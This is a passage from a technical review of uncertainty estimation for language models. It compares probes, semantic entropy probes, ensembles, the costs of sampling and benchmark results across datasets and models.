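This score needs recalibration before it can be used as a probability. Many other probes use logistic regression, which fits the weights directly to the labels and passes the weighted sum through the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses a small neural network instead of a single direction.

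Nearly all the computation goes into collecting the examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of computing on graphics processors, mostly to run the models and save their states. Fitting a probe to 10,000 saved states took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Applying a probe to Llama 3.1 8B takes about 4,096 multiplications, compared with billions for each token the model generates. Probes trained on only 160 labelled answers already ranked questions fairly well, and 2,560 were enough to match the full set of 48,540.

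Because the probe uses the state before the answer, it gives every answer to a question the same score. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this question had one of the highest scores among the questions it got wrong. A high score may therefore mean that the model has learned a lot about Milne, not that the date is right. If a probe uses the state at the end of the answer instead, its score can depend on what the model wrote.

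A few methods work without the target model's weights by using a second model. Liang and colleagues list two from 2024 that train a probe on the second model's internal states to predict the target model's output. One is called supervised uncertainty estimation. In the other, according to Shorinwa and colleagues, classifiers trained on a small model's states predicted a larger model's uncertainty, even on unfamiliar kinds of text.

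### How well probes carry over to new questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes only on TriviaQA and then tested them on five other sets of questions. For comparison, they asked the models for their confidence and trained a classifier that used only the text of the question. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
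|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K, school maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the classifier that used only the question text did slightly better than the probe. A company whose questions are all of one kind may therefore not need hidden states, and such a classifier also works with closed models. The probe did better on the next four sets, by a wide margin on three of them. Stated confidence was the weakest signal on average, although on simple sums Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence scored 0.913 and its probe scored 0.835.

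On GSM8K, the probe did little better than chance, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the hidden states contain useful information about these problems, but not along the direction that works for trivia. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that some probes had learned cues that correlate with correctness in only one dataset.

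Results from 2026 also show that probes can do well within one domain. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881 on new tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so part of the probe's performance may come from detecting how long the task description is. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed to transfer between dissimilar ones.

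In the table, a probe trained on trivia worked on cities, birth years and sums but not on word problems. This supports a narrower conclusion than Liang and colleagues' statement that supervised probes "generalize poorly". A team planning to use a probe needs labelled answers from each kind of task it expects, at least for testing. With a few hundred labels per task, the team could also train a separate probe for each.

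### Semantic entropy probes

Another approach needs no correct answers for training. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among sampled answers. For each training question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and saved a hidden state from the end of either the question or the answer. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy.

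Next they split the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the threshold that kept the values in each group closest to the group's average. If five questions had entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.9, the threshold would fall between 0.5 and 1.6. Finally, they trained the probe, a logistic regression that predicts the group from the hidden state. Repeated sampling is needed only for training. After that, the probe can estimate the probability that the entropy is high from a single answer, or from the question alone.

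The probes predicted which group a question belonged to with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest values came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, but these are less impressive than they look because many of its questions are yes-or-no questions. This limits how many meanings the answers can have, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of question.

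A second test is better evidence that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with a passage that contained the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as correctness probes on datasets that both had trained on. On other datasets, semantic entropy probes did better in all six comparisons, by 0.022 to 0.105 AUROC. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects are easy in one dataset, which wouldn't help on another. Neither kind of probe did as well as sampling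 ten answers.

A probe trained on semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats across samples, as sampling does. Semantic entropy is low for those questions, so the probe learns to treat them as safe. Average results can hide this drawback. A correctness probe is trained on the same questions with the label "wrong", so it is a better choice for a user worried about repeated errors.

### Four points of measurement

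Liang and colleagues have a general argument for why the place of measurement matters. They distinguish four points in a model's computation:

- the updates that the parts of each layer add to the hidden state. These parts are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately;
- the hidden state, which is the sum of the updates;
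- the token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state;
- the meanings of the possible answers.

Each step from one point to the next discards information. Updates of 2 and 3 give the same total as updates of 4 and 1, so the hidden state doesn't show what each part contributed. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, so the probabilities don't show how large the logits were. Grouping answers by meaning discards differences in wording.

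If two cases look identical at one point in a model's computation but differ in the property being predicted, no formula applied at that point or later can tell them apart. For example, a model could produce the same wording with the same probabilities whether it copied an answer from a document it was given or recalled it from training, while the updates from its individual attention heads could differ. When the later point already has enough information to predict the property, measuring earlier only adds irrelevant detail.

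The argument is about what information is present, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a given estimator may be unable to use it. In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is correct exactly when they are equal. The state therefore determines correctness completely. But the states for right answers, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the states for wrong answers. A probe based on the difference between these averages has an AUROC of 0.5, as does every other linear probe. The product of the two numbers ranks the answers perfectly, even though it contains less information than the state.

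Sampling has a similar advantage over a linear probe. The hidden states for a question and the model's weights together determine the probability of every possible answer, but computing those probabilities requires running the model on each continuation. Sampling does this for a few continuations, whereas a linear probe has to estimate the result from a single weighted sum.

### How much the internals add

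Liang and colleagues tested their ordering on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers, and MMLU is multiple choice. The researchers generated one greedy answer and 20 sampled answers per question and computed eight measures of meaning, such as semantic entropy and the size of the largest group. They then added ten measures based on token probabilities, then the hidden state at the end of the greedy answer, and finally measures of the component updates. At each stage they trained a classifier to predict whether the greedy answer was correct. Averaged over the three models, the AUROCs were:

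| Information available to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| … plus token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| … plus the hidden state | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| … plus component updates | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

The averages rise in the predicted order, but by at most 0.025 in total. The largest single step was on PopQA, where adding the hidden state raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.929 to 0.965. Every row includes the 20 sampled answers, so the experiment shows that the internals add little, on average, once the samples are available. It doesn't show that a hidden state can replace sampling.

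In three of the 27 steps, the AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.005 when the classifier was given more measures. Extra measures can't remove information, so either the classifier used the information less well or the test questions happened to be unfavorable. Published scores also did worse than the trained classifiers. Semantic entropy captured most of what the classifier could extract from the meanings. The gap was largest for a simplified version of RAUQ, a method that uses attention weights and so has access to the earliest point.

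The hidden state helped most in detecting wrong answers that the model had given with high token probability, at least on the two short-answer datasets. The average gain may therefore understate its value for finding confident errors. These errors were still hard to find because the classifiers at all four points did worse as the model's confidence rose.

### Ensembles and Bayesian adapters

A probe uses the states of one model with one set of weights. Older methods compare several sets. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points, and a Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution and draws from it repeatedly. Both allow a calculation that a single model doesn't:

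H[y | x] = E_θ H[y | x, θ] + I[y; θ | x].

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The right side adds the average entropy of the individual predictions, each made with its own weights θ, to a term for how much those predictions disagree. If two models each give answers A and B a 50% chance apiece, the total is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one model gives A a 100% chance and the other gives B a 100% chance, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement, which more training data could reduce.

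Shorinwa and colleagues call Bayesian networks prohibitively resource-intensive, and simple arithmetic shows why. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An ensemble of five needs 70 gigabytes, five training runs and five times the computation per answer. A Bayesian version has to store at least a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubles the memory. Recording how the weights vary together would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ more numbers.

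Versions that need less compute confine the uncertainty to a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a trained weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. LoRA ensembles train several adapters for one model. Laplace-LoRA trains a single adapter and then fits a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. During training, BLoB learns a mean and a spread for each weight in A, but only a single value for each weight in B.

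Adapters save much memory and training, but less computation in use, because each set of adapter weights needs its own run of the model. Ou and colleagues rate the consumption of all three methods as high, the same as for full deep ensembles, so the rating doesn't reflect how much less training an adapter takes. They rate TFB, which makes an existing adapter Bayesian without further training, as medium.

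Most of the evidence for these methods is about calibration. Ou and colleagues list it as the only property evaluated for LoRA ensembles, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, although Liang and colleagues record a ranking test for one LoRA ensemble. A user with labelled answers can often fix calibration with less computation by using Platt scaling, so adapters make most sense for a team that is fine-tuning a model anyway. All the adapters share the frozen weights, so an error from the original training can appear in every member of the ensemble without causing any disagreement that would reveal it.

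### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a network compute and how they produce its output. Shorinwa and colleagues made it one of the four classes in their survey, although researchers had rarely used it to measure uncertainty. They hoped to see particular patterns of activity linked to uncertainty, but warned that a probe reveals correlation, not causation.

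Liang and colleagues list 69 methods based on a model's hidden states or component updates, 48 of them published in 2025 or 2026. They class 59 of the 69 as surrogates, which use internal signals to predict a property of the output, such as whether the answer is correct. Most of the growth has therefore been in prediction, with less progress in explaining where a model's uncertainty comes from.

Some newer work is closer to what Shorinwa and colleagues had in mind. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list with only a few entries active at a time, which makes each entry easier to interpret. HalluSAE (April 2026) computes its score from these entries. U-Space (October 2026) measures a hidden state along four directions associated with uncertainty and combines the result with token entropy. Other methods use attention to check whether an answer is based on a supplied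 document, for instance by comparing the attention on the document with the attention on the text the model has already written.

To show more than correlation, researchers have to change the internal signal and observe the effect. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), as cited by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, did this with directions related to whether a model knows about a person or thing, and found that they affect whether the model refuses to answer. Liang and colleagues propose using such interventions to validate scores without labels. An intervention can show that a signal influences a model's behaviour, but researchers still need labelled answers to find out whether the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

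## What sampling costs and what it buys

API customers can't use probes, so most have to either ask the model for its confidence or sample more answers. Sampling ten extra answers can multiply the bill by eleven or only double it, depending on how long the prompt and answers are.

### The parts of the bill

*LLM Inference Serving* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides generating an answer into two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a KV cache. During decoding, it uses those results to generate the answer without processing the prompt again. Ten answers to the same question can share one prefill, but each needs its own decoding.

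The table below gives the cost of a million questions at invented round prices: $2 per million prompt tokens, $0.20 per million prompt tokens the provider has already processed, and $10 per million generated tokens, including reasoning tokens. Real prices vary by model and change often, but the same calculation works with any price list.

| Request | One answer | Ten more answers | Ten more, prompt reused |
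|---|---|---|---|
| Short question: 100 prompt tokens, 20 generated | $400 | $4,400 | $2,600 |
| Question about a document: 5,000 prompt tokens, 20 generated | $10,200 | $112,200 | $22,200 |
| Question with reasoning: 100 prompt tokens, 5,020 generated | $50,400 | $554,400 | $552,600 |

Generating ten extra answers multiplies the cost of a query by eleven if the prompt is processed again for each one. Reusing the processed prompt lowers the multiple to about two for the question about a document, where the prompt accounts for nearly all the cost. With a reasoning model, reuse saves less than 1%, because nearly all the cost comes from the chain of reasoning, which the model must generate again for each answer.

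A company that runs its own model pays for processor time instead of tokens. Decoding a single answer leaves much of a graphics processor idle, so serving software handles many requests together, and ten short answers take much less than ten times as long as one. Long chains of reasoning benefit less because, as Li and colleagues explain, the KV cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so ten long chains may not fit in memory at once.

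Comparing the answers takes additional computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 90 runs of an entailment model. Five answers take 20 runs, and twenty take 380. Semantic entropy usually takes fewer runs, and its 12 comparisons in the Marie Curie example take at most 24. CoCoA compares only the answer given to the user with the samples, so ten samples require ten comparisons.

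These checks add relatively little computation when the answers come from a large model, but a lot when they come from a small one. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so decoding ten 20-token answers from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.8 trillion operations. Ninety checks of 60 tokens each, by an entailment model with 0.4 billion parameters, take about 4.3 trillion. If the answers come from a model with 70 billion parameters, the same checks add about 15% to the computation needed for decoding.

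Using a commercial language model to compare the answers can cost more than sampling them. At the prices above, 90 requests, each with 80 prompt tokens and one generated token, cost 1.5 cents in total, nearly four times as much as the ten short answers they compare. When answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, software can check whether they match without a language model.

Sending all the requests at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. The user still has to wait for the slowest answer. If one answer in ten takes more than a minute, a set of ten takes more than a minute 65% of the time. An application can show the first answer immediately and add the uncertainty score later, unless it needs the score to decide whether to show the answer.

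Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, advise against scores based on entailment models when speed matters. They point out that scores based on token probabilities add no delay or generation cost if the provider returns those probabilities.

### What cost classes hide

Ou and colleagues sort methods into three classes by the extra computation they need. Low-cost methods do calculations on existing outputs or make a single model call. Medium-cost methods make several calls, either to the model or to a helper such as an entailment model. High-cost methods involve training, fine-tuning or maintaining several models. The medium class includes both methods that make two calls and methods that make twenty. With the reasoning model in the table above, a two-call method would add 10 cents to each question and a twenty-call method about a dollar.

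The ratings of individual methods hide even larger differences. The next table assumes ten samples for each method that needs them.

| Method | Class | Extra answers | Helper runs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Low | 0 | 0 | No |
| P(True) | Low | 1 short reply | 0 | No |
| Deg-J, based on shared words | Low | 10 | 0 | No |
| MARS | Medium | 0 | 1 | No |
| Deg, based on entailment | Medium | 10 | 90 | No |
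| Semantic entropy | Medium | 10 | Up to 90 | No |
| Semantic entropy probe | High | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Deg-J and Deg need the same ten answers and differ only in how they compare them. Deg-J's low compute rating makes sense only if those answers already exist. MARS generates no extra answers, so with long answers it needs far less compute than Deg-J, even though it is in the class rated as needing more.

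The "high" compute class combines one-off and recurring computation. Training a semantic entropy probe on 2,000 questions takes about as many generated answers as scoring 2,000 questions by sampling. After that, the probe adds almost no computation per question, so it soon needs less in total than sampling. A deep ensemble of five models is in the same class but needs five runs for every answer. Comparing the methods' computation requires the number of extra answers, the number of helper runs and the amount of training, none of which the class specifies.

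### Three figures from Liu and colleagues

In their March 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues write that sampling costs $12,000 per million queries for models with trillions of parameters and improves AUROC by at most 0.02. They add that hybrid methods could achieve 90% of the best performance with 10% of the computation. The sources they cite for these figures don't show that sampling is a waste of money, although the figures together make it look like one.

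Liu and colleagues cite the survey by Li and colleagues for the $12,000 figure. That survey covers memory management, batching and cloud scheduling for language models, but it gives no dollar cost per query and does not discuss sampling to measure uncertainty. The figure therefore has no stated model, answer length or number of samples.

The figure of $12,000 per million queries also sounds larger than it is, because it comes to 1.2 cents per query. At the invented prices above, ten extra short answers cost a third of that, and ten extra answers with reasoning cost 42 times as much. Whether 1.2 cents is "prohibitive", as Liu and colleagues call it, depends on the use, but it would pay a reviewer earning $60 an hour for less than one second of work.

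Liu and colleagues leave out a condition attached to the 0.02 figure in its source, *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, a 2024 workshop paper. In that paper, Xiong, Santilli and colleagues compared methods on six datasets with six models and two ways of prompting. Sampling beat single-answer methods by at most 0.02 in over 65% of the settings. If they ran all 72 combinations, the gain may have been larger in up to 25 of them. They found a clear advantage for sampling on questions that test knowledge, where many users worry most about invented facts.

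Their other results better support methods that use little compute. The scores they compared were only moderately correlated, which suggests that the methods detect partly different signs of error. A simple combination of features from a single answer matched or outperformed the best existing methods.

Even an AUROC improvement of 0.02 can be worth $12,000. Suppose a model gets 200,000 of a million answers wrong, and the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of the correct answers, a score with an AUROC of 0.75 catches 54.5% of the errors and one with 0.77 catches 58.1%. The better score catches about 7,000 more errors, so the $12,000 comes to about $1.70 for each. That is worth paying if each error would lead to a wrong payment, but not if it would do little harm.

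No source in the passage directly supports the third figure. Liu and colleagues mention two signals that a hybrid might use and that need little computation: variation in attention and clusters of hidden states. For the first, they cite a 2018 paper, which predates the models in their survey. For the second, they cite kernel language entropy, though their own table of methods lists it as needing several answers and an additional model. They write only that hybrids "could" reach 90%, so the figure is better read as a hope than as a result.

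The 90% figure is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the AUROC itself or to its improvement over chance. If the best AUROC is 0.80, the first reading gives 0.72 and the second gives 0.77, since chance is 0.50. In Mbacke and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, the second measure varies widely by task. Their full method used 21 answers per question and a set of labelled questions. Stated confidence from a single answer achieved 96% of the full method's improvement over chance on SciQ, 90% on CommonsenseQA, 78% on Natural Questions and 47% on SimpleQA. A score from a single answer can therefore come close to the claimed trade-off on multiple-choice questions but fall far short of it on questions about obscure facts.

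### How many answers are enough

Agreement among samples is an estimate, so it has a margin of error. If a model gives a particular answer 60% of the time, the share of ten samples with that answer will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. With forty samples it will be off by about 8 points, because halving the error takes four times as many samples.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of each additional answer. They used three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and 17 question sets, most of them multiple choice. For each question, they generated ten answers of up to 60,000 tokens, each with a stated confidence. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the ten to see how well each score ranked the answers.

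They tested agreement, stated confidence and a simple combination of the two. Agreement is the share of the K answers that match the most common one, with ties broken at random. Stated confidence is the average over the answers that match. The combination is

score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence.

If two samples both give 42, with stated confidence of 90% and 80%, agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925. If the second sample had given 44 and the software had picked 42, agreement would be 0.5 and the combined score 0.70. With only two samples, agreement is always 0.5 or 1, so that alone leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence separates them.

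The AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks, were:

| Score | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combination, 2 answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
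| Combination, 5 answers | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Combination, 8 answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, the combined score did better with two answers than either signal alone did with eight. This also held within 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were law, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition). The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as the score used both signals.

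Outside mathematics, a second answer raised AUROC by 0.064, and the next six together added only about 0.02. At the invented prices above, the second answer would cost 5 cents per question and the other six 30 cents. Using two answers instead of eight cuts generation by 75%, but it lowers AUROC more in mathematics, by 0.042.

The average for mathematics overstates the benefit of the second answer because it gives equal weight to three tasks, one of which has only 60 AIME problems. On that task, AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895, with wide margins of error. On the other two, which have more than 1,300 questions each, it rose by 0.068 and 0.090, much closer to the gains in other subjects.

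With several samples, Del and colleagues score the most common answer, which may differ from the first, so some of the change in AUROC could come from a change in the answers. This is the relevant comparison for teams that already take a majority vote to improve accuracy, and they can compute the agreement score without drawing more samples.

Del and colleagues also tried using the second call as a judge, meaning another run of the model that reads the full reasoning and gives a confidence score. This was a much worse use of the money than getting a second independent answer. The best judge beat the simplest request for stated confidence by less than 0.02 in mathematics and the humanities, and did slightly worse in science.

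These results may not apply to short factual answers in free text, where two correct answers can differ in wording and the model may write no reasoning. Bouchard and Chauhan provide some evidence on such answers, though with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a much older model. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and, for each question, generated one answer and 15 more to compare with it. They measured how well each score identified correct answers using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted).

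| Dataset | Best sampling score, 15 extra answers | Best token-probability score, no extra answers |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC, multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| NQ-Open, factual questions | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| SVAMP, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Sampling fifteen extra answers improved F1 by 0.01 to 0.07. This range slightly overstates the benefit of sampling, because the table shows the best of at least five sampling scores but the best of only two token-probability scores. High F1 values also depend heavily on the model's accuracy. On SVAMP, the model answered about 70% of questions correctly, so accepting every answer would already give an F1 of 0.82.

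Bouchard and Chauhan used 15 extra answers to make the comparison robust and note that fewer will do in practice. The examples in their software package, described in *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), use five. For a reasoning model that also states its confidence, Del and colleagues' results suggest starting with two and adding more only if a test on labelled answers shows a worthwhile gain.

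### Getting more information from each sample

Random sampling often produces the same answer repeatedly. If a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 95% and "Paris" 5%, ten samples will contain no "Paris" 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues conclude that a method's efficiency depends on what it resamples and on any helper structure it uses, so choosing samples better can help more than drawing more of them.

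*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) proposes replacing random sampling with beam search. Beam search keeps and extends several of the most probable partial answers at each step, so it produces different answers instead of copies. In the Warsaw example, a search that keeps two candidates would find both cities, and their token probabilities would show how likely the model is to generate each one. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho keep random sampling but steer the model away from meanings it has already produced. They report that this substantially reduces the number of samples needed.

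Both approaches require control over how the model picks tokens, which rules out most closed models. Beam search also works better for short answers than for reasoning, because the most probable reasoning chains may differ only in wording and lead to the same answer.

*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates uncertainty from a single generated answer, without a helper model. The method requires access to token probabilities. It groups tokens with similar meanings and adds up the probabilities within each group, so that a choice between synonyms doesn't count as uncertainty. The paper reports results comparable to those of leading methods with much less computation.

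### Stopping early

A team can also sample in stages. Suppose the software draws three answers, stops if they all agree, and otherwise draws seven more. A question that always gets the same answer then needs three samples instead of ten. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the question needs 4.9 samples on average. With three answers at 60%, 30% and 10%, it needs 8.3. Most of the reduction comes from easy questions, because doubtful ones still get nearly all ten samples.

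Stopping after three matching answers makes some doubtful questions look safe. If the possible answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, three samples all agree 24% of the time, and the question then gets the same score as a fact the model knows perfectly. Ten samples would all agree less than 1% of the time. Requiring four matching answers before stopping would reduce the risk to 14%, but every easy question would need an extra sample.

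If the software needs only a yes-or-no decision, it can stop sampling without loss once further samples can't change that decision. Suppose the rule is to show an answer if at least seven of ten samples agree with it. The software can stop at the seventh agreement or the fourth disagreement, so it needs only seven samples if all of them agree and four if none do. But it has to check each batch of samples before requesting the next, which gives up some of the speed of parallel calls.

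### Sampling only doubtful answers

Another way to save compute is to start with a score that needs little of it and sample only when that score is low. Li and colleagues describe a similar method for producing answers, FrugalGPT, which sends a question to a cheap model first and moves on to more expensive ones only if necessary.

Score B, the invented score from the section on ranking and calibration, shows how much this can save. Drawing ten samples for each of its 1,000 questions takes 11,000 answers, counting the original answers. Sampling only the 400 questions whose answers scored 0.80 takes 5,000, a saving of 55%. The 30 errors among the other 600 answers then go unchecked, although sampling might have missed some of them anyway. If Score B were no better than chance, the 600 unsampled answers would contain about 180 errors instead of 30.

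The saving therefore depends on the share of questions that are sampled, and the loss depends on how many confident errors the first-stage score misses. This makes stated confidence a risky first stage for obscure facts, where it poorly separated GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest reserving extra samples for high-risk outputs such as medical diagnoses. Choosing by subject means that a confidently wrong diagnosis still gets checked. A team can combine the two rules by always drawing extra samples where mistakes have serious consequences and using the low-compute score for everything else.

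### Sampling from a smaller model

Samples can also come from a cheaper model. If its price per token is a tenth of the large model's and its answers are the same length, ten samples cost as much as one answer from the large model. The score can then be the share of samples that agree with the large model's answer.

This share depends on what the small model has learned. If it has never learned where Marie Curie was born, its answers will vary and make a correct answer from the large model look uncertain. Both models may also have learned the same common misconception, in which case the small model's answers will appear to confirm an error. The method is most useful when the same questions are difficult for both models.

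Asking a second model for a verdict takes even less compute, but it worked poorly in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests. They had either the same model or a different one label each Gemini answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. On all six datasets, the better of the two judges had an F1 0.04 to 0.26 lower than the best token-probability score. On SVAMP its F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.82 for accepting every answer. Current models are probably better judges, but a team can check before relying on one. The team would score a few hundred labelled answers from the large model twice, once with the judge and once with the large model's own samples. The difference in AUROC measures how much worse the judge is at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

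## What head-to-head tests found

Xia and colleagues compared 12 methods and Ou and colleagues compared 21, each on shared sets of questions. Neither group had invented any of the methods it tested, whereas a paper that introduces a method usually compares it with a few rivals its inventors chose. No method was best on every task in either test. The rankings changed with the type of question, the model, and whether the model wrote out its reasoning. They may also partly reflect how the researchers decided which answers were correct.

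### One model, five kinds of question

Xia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their simplest strong score, NLI, uses an entailment model to compare the final answer with each of 20 samples and averages the entailment probabilities. This average is nearly the same as the confidence Deg assigns to a single answer. INSIDE, the only one of the 12 that needs hidden states, measures how widely those states spread across the samples.

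| Dataset | Type of question | Strongest scores | Weakest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | Stated confidence | Perplexity and INSIDE, near chance |
| SciQ | Multiple choice, about 95% answered correctly | Most scores, including P(True) | Perplexity, near chance |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers | NLI, discrete semantic entropy | Stated confidence, perplexity |
| GSM8K | School maths with written steps | NLI, both versions of semantic entropy | INSIDE, below chance |
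| SimpleQA | Short answers about obscure facts | Stated confidence, P(True) | NLI, both versions of semantic entropy |

Xia and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to the answer format. A multiple-choice answer has fixed wording, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and the model's self-reported confidence can capture some of it. Free-text answers also vary in wording, and an entailment model removes the variation that would otherwise distort the score.

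SimpleQA doesn't fit this explanation, because its answers are free text too. Withholding the answers with the lowest NLI scores did not make the remaining ones more accurate. Xia and colleagues suggest that entailment-based scores fail when the model's lack of knowledge is too great. With GPT-4.1, Mbacke and colleagues found the opposite order on SimpleQA, so the dataset alone can't explain the failure. The choice of model or the way Xia and colleagues graded the answers may explain it.

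They conclude that P(True) is "well-calibrated" on SciQ and perplexity is not. But they measured ranking, not calibration, so their result shows only that P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better than perplexity did.

### Do Deg and EigV win?

Ou and colleagues tested four small open models (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which they accessed through its API. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming problems. They ran 16 methods on answers that the open models gave directly, and 21 on answers that followed written reasoning.

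Ou and colleagues credit sequence probability, one of the 16 methods, to Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. LM-Polygraph is a software package for uncertainty estimation, and running every method from one package avoids differences caused by separate implementations. Sequence probability came second in Ou and colleagues' overall ranking for direct answers, ahead of most methods that need sampling.

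Their headline is that Deg and EigV "consistently outperform other UQ approaches". It comes from a league table that averages seven measures over the four open models. The AUROCs on TriviaQA, for direct answers, show how much the average conceals:

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.573 |
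| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 | – |
| BSDetector | 0.723 | 0.760 | 0.450 | 0.528 | 0.582 |
| MARS | 0.717 | 0.824 | 0.626 | 0.584 | – |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 | – |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 | – |

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller introduced in 2024, is a weighted average of the agreement among sampled answers and the model's own rating of whether its answer is correct.

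Deg did far better than the other methods on the Llama models but worse than several of them on the Qwen models. Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, beat Deg by 0.064 with Qwen3 4B but trailed it by 0.230 with Llama 3.2 3B. Model family therefore mattered more than the choice between most of the methods.

The same split appears on the other datasets. For direct answers, Deg or EigV had the highest AUROC in four of the 12 combinations of open model and dataset, all four with Llama. They led in none of the three tests with DeepSeek-V3, which the league table leaves out. On HumanEval with Qwen3 1.7B, P(True) reached 0.703, perplexity 0.638 and Deg 0.546. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each score has a margin of error of more than 0.04, and the gap between perplexity and Deg could be partly due to chance.

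Deg and EigV have the best mean AUROC over the 12 combinations, 0.635, compared with 0.590 for sequence probability. Their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.004 in any test, so their results amount to a single finding. NumSet, which only counts the distinct meanings among the samples, averages 0.634, so a developer could implement this simplest of the three methods with almost no loss in ranking performance.

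### Problems in the league table

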